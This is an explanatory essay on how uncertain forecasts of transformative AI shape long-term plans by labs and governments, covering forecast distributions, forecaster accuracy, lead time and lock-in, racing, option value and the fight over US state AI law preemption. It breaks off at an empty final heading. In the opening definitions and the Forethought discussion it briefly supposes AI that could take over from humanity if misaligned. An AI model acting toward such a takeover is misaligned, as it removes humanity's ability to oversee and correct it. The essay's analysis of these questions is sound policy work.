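# How Unpredictable AI Timelines Affect Long-Term Planning by Labs and Governments

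## AI timelines and the plans that depend on them

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters use different levels, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental work; superintelligence, which is AI well beyond any person; and AI that can do AI research without human help. The level that matters most for planning is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation as a whole. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers for it: AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong aims, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord picks this level because it is likely to disrupt any plan that has not yet produced its benefits.

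Labs and governments have to make many plans without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, start safety research that takes years to mature. They commit to buying compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need) before they know how much revenue it will bring in. Governments pass laws that take effect long after the vote. How well these decisions turn out depends partly on that timing.

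### Why a timeline is a distribution

Forecasters often reduce a timeline to a single year, which leaves out most of what they believe. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI and now at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, published a full probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out 10% of the probability at each end, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

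Ord splits the same curve by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Newspapers have confused the mode of a timeline forecast with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several outlets that compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change in the forecast look bigger than it was.

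A distribution over arrival dates also gives the chance that a long project will be useful in time. If a project needs five years to do any good, that chance is the probability that transformative AI takes longer than five years. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from first outline to real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5, so the book has roughly an 80% chance of having influence in time. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the chance was about even.

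AI timelines are deeply uncertain, meaning that the people planning around them do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would produce them. Ordinary risk management relies on known odds. An insurer, for example, cannot say whose house will burn but knows roughly how many will. Forecasters can estimate when transformative AI will arrive, but they have no past arrivals to check their estimates against.

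Ord responds to this disagreement by using a wider probability distribution. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to have a better view, and not everyone who believes that can be right. Ord's approach is sensible, but combining forecasts requires weights, and people can disagree about those too, since no data set shows which are correct. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Weighting the two equally gives a combined forecast of at least 35%, while giving Erdil four times as much weight can lower it to about 26%.

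### What the forecasts date

Forecasts that look far apart are sometimes about different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November revision, mostly forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much more demanding test and covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction.

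| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, in Forethought | Early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
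| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050; a quarter of the probability before 2039, a quarter after 2065 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
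| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Full automation is harder to achieve than automated AI research, so differences in definition explain some of the gap between the last row and the two above it. The expert panel's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The date also refers to when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives. The institute closed the survey on May 11, before several prominent forecasters changed their minds that summer and autumn.

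Not everyone thinks planners should look for a single date. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the prospect of AI that improves itself, but argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, the table is less useful to a labour ministry than to a lab's security team.

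### How the forecasts have moved

Over the long run, the expected arrival of AGI has moved much closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait fell by about 30% between the two surveys, although Forethought notes that the 80% intervals still ranged from years to centuries. A forecast of 10 to 20 years, which was considered short before ChatGPT, is now considered sceptical.

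Over shorter spans, forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 (a reconstruction from a related forecast) and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025, the end of 2029 that August, and December 2030 by January 2026. Eli Lifland, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, went from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026. Wiblin (2026) describes a wider rapid shift towards short timelines in early 2025, prompted by the first "reasoning" models, and a reversal in the second half of the year that left expected timelines longer than before the shift.

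Timelines then shortened again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the two medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than its forecasters expected. In August, Kokotajlo put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, everyone who wrote the group's update thought 2027 likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Erdil has also moved, more gently, from a median of 2045 for automating remote work to one of 2040 for full automation.

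In the first year of a five-year plan made in January 2026, AI timeline forecasts were revised twice, by a year or more each time. It would have been foolish to rebuild the plan after each revision, and perhaps equally foolish to ignore the revisions entirely.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts of the next year or two can be checked, and most have turned out too slow. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 169 people on 38 questions that they answered in 2022 and that resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also underestimated it. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. Experts expected models to manage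 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

Nearly all forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and had expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

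Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

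Short-term forecasting scores have not yet shown who is right about the long run. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median of 421 forecasters was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), but far too low on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. This is because people with long timelines need not expect slow progress on benchmarks. They can predict next year's test results perfectly and still think the tests measure little of what transforming an economy would take.

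### What nobody knows, and what labs don't publish

Everyone shares some of the uncertainty. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI makes AI research more efficient without any additional chips, that research produces better AI, and the loop runs a very long way before it fizzles out. Erdil thinks this is 10–20% likely over the next three years. Evidence from the loop's early stages may not show where it stops, and no lab knows the answer.

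Forecasters face the same difficulty in choosing a trend to extend. The AI Futures Project long relied on METR's task-length measure to predict when AI would replace a lab's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what task length would correspond to that point, or whether any finite length would. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, and different choices can produce vastly different dates from the same data. Economists and technologists remain far apart on the broader question of AI's effects, even with an incentive to find common ground. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the cause may lie more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

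Other facts are known only inside the labs. Lifland and Kokotajlo could not rule out that some company had trained a model with far more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, because companies reveal so little about their training runs. The November 2026 revision showed that much of the group's apparent uncertainty about the future came from not knowing how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a less than 4% chance that this speed-up would reach a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Then METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published estimates that the forecasters read as implying a speed-up of that size.

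Outsiders can try to infer what insiders know from what they say, but it is hard to judge how much to discount those statements. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, while Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. A disclosure rule could, within months, reduce the uncertainty that comes from insiders' private information, but no rule can do that for uncertainty about the software-only singularity.

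### Lead time, warning time and lock-in

How much an unknown date hurts a plan depends on three quantities. The first is *lead time*, the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect. If a legislature requires outside testing of frontier models and gives a new regulator two years to hire staff and write standards, the law's lead time is two years, even if legislators consider the testing urgent.

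*Warning time* is the time between clear evidence that an event is coming and the event itself. For example, a lab's safety plan might promise much tighter security once tests show that a model can do most of an AI researcher's job. If a model that can do all of it follows four months later, the warning time is four months. But if the security work takes a year, the plan fails even though the lab kept its promise.

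*Lock-in* is the cost of reversing a commitment. If a lab signs a ten-year data-centre contract and demand has not come after three years, it still owes seven years of payments, minus whatever it can recover by subletting the building.

If warning time exceeds lead time, a planner can wait for the evidence. If it does not, the planner has to start on the basis of a forecast, and lock-in makes a wrong start hard to undo. US export controls on advanced chips show how much a policy's effects can depend on when transformative AI arrives. According to Ord, the White House recognised while drafting the controls that they might push China to build a stronger chip industry of its own, but was thinking in terms of short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build that industry.

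People who agree that AI timelines are unpredictable still fall into roughly four camps on what to do. The first would plan for early arrival, since that is when the world will be least prepared. The second would wait for evidence, because rules and purchases made too soon are likely to be the wrong ones. The third wants labs and governments to commit now to institutions and rules that can change as evidence comes in. The fourth wants labs and states to set the pace of development by agreement rather than treat the date as given. Much of their disagreement is about facts: whether warning will come early enough to act on, whether an unknown date makes rivals give up caution for speed because someone else might get there first, and how easily a safety plan, a compute contract or a law can be revised.

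## The case for planning on early arrival

A government can plan for early arrival without thinking it likely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but that doesn't justify the mayor in acting as if it won't.

The world would be poorly prepared for AI that arrived soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes a scenario where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. In that scenario, few governments, and few industries outside software, have adopted AI widely. The US government has no major safety research programme, and there is no binding international agreement on transformative AI. Progress after that point is also probably faster than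 it would be in 2035, because better software can speed up AI research sooner than better chip factories can, so institutions would have less time to catch up.

Planners can also plan more precisely for the near future, because they know roughly which companies, methods and politicians will matter in 2027 but mostly don't for 2035. Ord points out that neither large language models nor the transformer design behind them existed nine years before he wrote. A pledge made in 2026 for 2035 could bind a lab to safeguards for a kind of AI that nobody builds any more.

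Oscar Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round, because a late arrival leaves time to change strategy. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end.

Which arrival dates to focus on also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the remaining danger probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, so an optimist should work on that case. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may do better to work on late arrival, where there is still a chance of success.

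### What a late finish costs

The most direct argument for short projects is that long ones may finish too late. If a project is useful only if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, its expected value is the value it would have if finished in time, multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, 35% during the next presidential term, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. On those odds, a project that finishes by January 2029 keeps 72% of its value, one that finishes by January 2033 keeps 37%, and one that finishes by January 2037 keeps 24%. To be the better choice, the 2033 project must be worth about 1.9 times as much as the 2029 one before this discount (72 ÷ 37), and the 2037 project three times as much.

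The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown, but it doesn't cover later years. To extend the calculation, the table uses two assumptions. The first is that AI better than top experts does not arrive during 2028, which favors slow projects. The second is that the odds from January 2029 are the same as in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast.

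| Project finishes by | Value kept, early-2026 forecast | Value kept if the chance before 2028 is 35% | Value kept if the chance before 2028 is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 65% | 35% |
| January 2033 | 37% | 33% | 18% |
| January 2037 | 24% | 22% | 12% |

Every project loses value, but the ratio between the 2029 and 2033 projects is still about 1.9. Arrival in 2027 would ruin both, so a higher chance of it gives no reason to prefer either. Only the chance of arrival between the two finishing dates can change the ratio. In Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, that chance was 49%, given no arrival before January 2029. Raising it to 70% would lift the ratio to 3.3. If two quiet years led forecasters to lower it to 30%, the ratio would drop to 1.4.

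The November forecast makes much more difference to measures that work immediately. Under the early-2026 figures, a project finishing in 2033 had to be 2.7 times as valuable as one that took effect immediately, and now it has to be between 3 and 5.6 times as valuable. The forecast is therefore a strong reason to speed up anything that can help in 2027, but a much weaker reason to choose a two-year project over a six-year one.

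The calculation also undervalues long projects, since it treats a late one as worthless when it may only be disrupted. If a late project kept a quarter of its value, the original ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.5.

### How much influence a planner has

The decision depends on both the chance of finishing in time and how much good the planner could do, which may vary with when AI arrives. A small team might matter a great deal if AI arrives in 2028, when few people are working on the problem, but hardly at all if it arrives in 2040, when every large government is working on it.

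Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, from the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, shows how this can reverse a decision. It considers someone deciding whether to do a master's degree in public policy, which would take up 2027 and 2028 and make their work 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. The essay starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

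On those figures the degree is worth taking, because the student gives up the 15% before 2029 but gains 40% of the next 45%, or 18%. Multiplier then weights work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, and later work one-third as heavily. After rescaling to 100%, the four periods get 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now gives up 44 points to gain about 17, so they should go straight to work.

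Multiplier adapted these weights from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and concedes that they may be totally wrong. But the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, which is far below the threefold weight. Anyone who accepts that the problem is even modestly more neglected today will therefore reach the same answer.

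A bigger problem is that planners may not have the most influence if AI arrives early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year. If he is right, work on surviving a 2027 arrival might achieve less than work aimed at 2030, even though far fewer people are working on the 2027 case. The most useful work for 2027 would then be to gain more time.

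Forethought also questions the assumption that scenarios in which AI arrives early matter most. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very early and fast transition makes extreme concentrations of power more likely. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by up to about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this. It favours the later scenario for funders, because new projects need time to grow before they can use tens of billions of dollars well. Work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, does the most good if AI is more than ten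 years away.

The same reasoning gives labs a stronger case than governments for planning on early arrival. Today's leading labs would probably build transformative AI if it came in 2027, but rivals may have overtaken them by 2035, so they can expect to have more influence if it comes early. A government will still be there in 2035, whoever leads it, and its large resources take years to put to use, so it has more reason to divide its effort between early and late arrival.

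As a rule of thumb, Delaney plans around the 30th percentile of a timeline, the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, that date was just after January 2029. In the November figures, it is before 2028, which leaves time for very little beyond what is already under way.

### Preparing faster and getting there first

Some people who plan for early arrival want to prepare faster, with better security, testing and emergency plans. Others want their own country to build the most powerful AI before its rivals do.

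"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), made a well-known case for reaching superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive in war as the technology that let a US-led coalition defeat Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground fighting in 1991. He also thought China could catch up by building more power stations and data centres and stealing American algorithms.

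Aschenbrenner also thought a lead mattered for safety, because developers might need to pause for, say, six months during the most dangerous stretch of progress. A country two years ahead could pause and still be ahead, while one with a two-month lead would probably keep racing. He dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful because each side would have too much to gain by breaking it and too much to fear if the other did.

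US policy aims to win the AI race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*), opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan's official summary gives no date for the arrival of advanced AI, and its main measures, such as removing regulation, expanding the electricity grid and restoring chip manufacturing, would suit a long contest as well as a short one. The plan also includes investment in AI evaluations, research into how models work and the government's capacity to respond to AI incidents. It is therefore partly about preparation, and a government could follow it without any view on timelines.

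A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. Racing to widen the lead can also bring arrival forward for everyone. If racing moved Kokotajlo's whole early-2026 forecast one year earlier, a safety project due in January 2029 would keep about 63% of its value instead of 72%, assuming the 35% chance of arrival during the next term is spread evenly over its four years. Racing would still be reasonable if the extra lead added more safety than the project lost, but Aschenbrenner doesn't show that it would.

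Theft could also erase the lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Aschenbrenner was just as worried about theft and wanted the labs locked down quickly. People who want to prepare and people who want to win can at least agree on security.

Critics have also challenged other parts of the argument. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world it warns of. Dubach's later *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found the forecasts with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls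 had departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. This is a problem for a strategy that depends on a government guarding its lead and then choosing to use it up.

### Ord's case for slower work

Ord agrees that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, but he disagrees with specialists who dismiss anything slow. On his own forecast, the risk of finishing too late reduces the value of a book that takes him five years by only a fifth. Many people's best option is several times better than their second best, so a loss of that size wouldn't change their choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He accepts that work on AI safety may do more good now, while fewer people are doing it, and that this can matter more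 than the risk of finishing late.

Slow projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance was an obscure idea when Ord first heard of it from Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. However, Ord picked these successes, and including the organisations and fields that did not grow would lower the average growth.

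Whether growth makes up for the risk of delay depends on the forecast. Suppose an organisation does all its good at the end, and AI has a fixed chance of arriving in each year before then. Ord's 20% chance of arrival over five years is about 4% a year, so the organisation needs to grow by only about 5% a year to justify waiting. Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures for 2029–2032 imply about 15% a year, which requires growth of about 18%. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement at 10–25% a year, which is well above 5% but may or may not reach 18%. If the chance of arrival in the coming year is 35–65%, the organisation would have to grow by at least half, and perhaps nearly triple, within the year.

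Ord also worries that AI safety specialists are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. A hedge gives early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify and keeps other work going in case AI comes late, whereas a bet gives up most of that other work. Ord isn't sure which the field is doing, because it is hard to see everyone's work at once. Multiplier suggests that the field's present balance may be close to the one its weighted figures support. Delaney suggests measuring how the effort is divided, which would do more to settle the question than another argument about principles.

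### Clark's dilemma

In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought powerful AI was likely to arrive during the current presidential term, but he worried about backing policies that make sense only if it does (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 405*). Until then he had recommended measures that would be useful whenever it arrived: independent testing organisations, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, more chips and electricity, and better security at labs. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful systems came in late 2026 or 2027.

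People might regret Clark's stronger options. Extreme security would make hacking and insider theft harder, but it would also make life at a lab miserable and slow its research. If AI took longer than expected, labs might tire of the restrictions and swing back to weaker ones. Compulsory outside testing before release would add friction and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Dramatic public warnings might get politicians to act, but they could also give criminals ideas, and if the dangers didn't appear, nobody would listen next time. Clark offered no solution beyond more open discussion.

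Planners can judge a measure by comparing its benefit if AI comes early with its harm if AI comes late. With a 28% chance of early arrival, the benefit has to be about 2.6 times the harm. At 35% it has to be 1.9 times, and at 65% a benefit of just over half the harm is enough. Under the November forecasts, many measures that Clark would have regretted if AI came late become worth the risk. Forecasters may revise those forecasts again before a law could take effect, so it helps if a measure is easy to undo. A lab can't take back a false alarm, but it can relax its security rules or send staff back to ordinary offices.

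*Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects the dilemma. It argues that a policy is probably too fragile to bother with if every forecast update changes whether it is worthwhile. The essay instead favors an indefinite pause on frontier development until it is safe to continue. But the downside of a pause depends on timelines too. If dangerous AI is thirty years away, pausing now would give up many years of benefits for protection that nobody needs yet.

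The choice seems less absolute in Clark's own lists, which both include security, as a sensible investment in one and an extreme regime in the other. A lab can put the basic protections in place now and work out in advance how it would impose the harsher ones. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if it doesn't.

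## The case for waiting for evidence

Anyone who prepares for AI to arrive early has to guess which dangers to prepare for. People who would rather wait think these guesses are usually poor, and that a law or data centre based on a bad guess is hard to undo. They can accept that AI might arrive within two years and still want to delay binding rules and irreversible spending until they know more. In the meantime, they would take only cheap or reversible measures.

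### Rules aimed at the wrong target

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping. Personal computers made most of the act obsolete almost immediately. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, compares the act with the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which looks better in hindsight.

California nearly made a similar mistake with AI. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, built on a model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. That slightly overstates the problem, since the law would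 still have covered every model above the threshold, but changing the figure would have required a new bill. Earlier drafts had a definition that was easier to update. Legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure startups that the law wouldn't apply to them.

Anthropic has had the same trouble with its voluntary safety framework, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that if a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter very little will probably take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks won't be on the list. A company can rewrite its list much more easily than Congress can change a law. In 2023, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law.

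These are hand-picked cases, so they illustrate how early rules go wrong without showing how often.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, argued in 1980 that while a technology is young, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

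People who would wait tend to stress the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. People who would act early stress the second half, that the technology is hard to change once it is widely used. Collingridge himself advised making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open. He thought this was easier with many small units than with a few very large ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure.

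By that standard, a guess is a poor basis for building a huge AI data centre or passing a statute that only another statute can change. Waiting to regulate keeps the law flexible, but it is also risky to let hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI models before anyone has tested them properly, because the technology then becomes harder to change.

AI may be an especially hard case. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later study of the dilemma in practice, lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that have been more difficult to manage, and that description fits general-purpose AI well.

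### How much waiting is worth

Economists have studied the same problem in business investment. A company usually can't get its money back after building a factory, but it can often wait a year before building. Bernanke argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that investors in this position have to weigh the extra returns from committing early against what they would learn by waiting.

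According to Bernanke's 1980 working paper, an investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. A project with a very large expected profit can fail this test if a short delay costs little and might reveal a disaster. Possible good news adds nothing to the value of waiting, because an investor who had already committed would not regret it.

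Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) by comparing the chance to invest later with a financial option. An investor who commits gives up this "option value", which can be large. McDonald and Siegel showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) that, under quite ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs.

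The same reasoning applies to an AI law. Suppose a rule costs 50 units and saves 200 if AI arrives early, which has a 30% chance, but saves nothing if AI arrives late. Adopting the rule now has an expected value of 0.3 × 200 − 50 = 10. If the legislature waits until it knows when AI will arrive, and adopts the rule only if AI is coming early, the expected value is 0.3 × (200 − 50) = 45. Waiting is better by 35, which is the 70% chance that the rule is useless multiplied by its cost of 50.

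This assumes that the legislature always finds out in time. If *q* is the chance that the warning comes too late for the rule to do any good, waiting is worth 45 × (1 − *q*). This drops below 10 once *q* is more than about 78%, so a legislature could expect the warning to come too late three times out of four and still be right to wait.

Higher stakes strengthen the case for acting now. If the rule would save 1,000, acting now is worth 250 and waiting is worth 285. Waiting is still better by 35, because a useless rule still costs 50, but a late warning loses far more than it did at lower stakes. A 12% chance of a late warning is enough to make acting now the better choice.

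| Assumptions | Acting now | Waiting, if the warning always comes in time | Chance of late warning above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule saves 200; 30% chance of early arrival | 10 | 45 | 78% |
| Same, but repeal recovers half the rule's cost | 27.5 | 45 | 39% |
| Rule saves 200; 65% chance of early arrival | 80 | 97.5 | 18% |
| Rule saves 1,000; 30% chance of early arrival | 250 | 285 | 12% |
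| Same, but a rule written now has only a 50% chance of addressing the right danger | 100 | 285 | 65% |

The case for waiting is strongest in the last row. Large stakes alone do little to justify early action if legislators are as likely as not to regulate the wrong thing. In the second row, they can act sooner by writing rules that are easy to repeal. The third row uses the top of the range in Lifland and colleagues' November forecast. Anyone who accepts that figure has much less reason to wait than in the original example.

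Option value can also favour acting early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that although the unrecoverable cost of complying with an environmental policy is usually a reason to wait, damage to an ecosystem may also be permanent. That is a reason to act now, even when an ordinary cost-benefit comparison goes against the policy. For AI, the case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a rule about, say, biased hiring software than for one meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

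### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on US states enforcing their AI laws. Duffy's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* reported that the ban would have covered many existing laws as well as proposed ones, including those on sexually explicit and political deepfakes. Senate Republicans tied federal money for internet infrastructure to compliance.

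Supporters of the ban included the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. The ban was also the top priority of big technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Some technology leaders wanted a single federal law because they feared a patchwork of state laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which was sympathetic to the ban, counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more on the way. This is a serious argument for anyone worried about premature rules, since each of the fifty legislatures could make mistakes. It is less persuasive against laws on deepfakes, which were already doing harm.

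Amodei objected to the ban in a June 2025 *New York Times* essay and wanted federal transparency standards instead. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* quotes him calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology advancing so quickly.

The ban's opponents also included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senator Ted Cruz, who had proposed the Senate version, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, but the deal collapsed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on timing. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected because they valued their own states' AI rules or didn't want to risk the internet grants.

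Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a much shorter ban of three years as part of a wider federal framework (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The ban would have covered only state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

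The dispute continued in late November 2026. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt since December 2025 to override state AI laws, arguing that no president or agency could erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). After the midterm elections, Londono argued for light regulation of core concerns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). He noted that some members of the new Congress wanted heavier rules, but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

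### Is a ban on rules a way of waiting?

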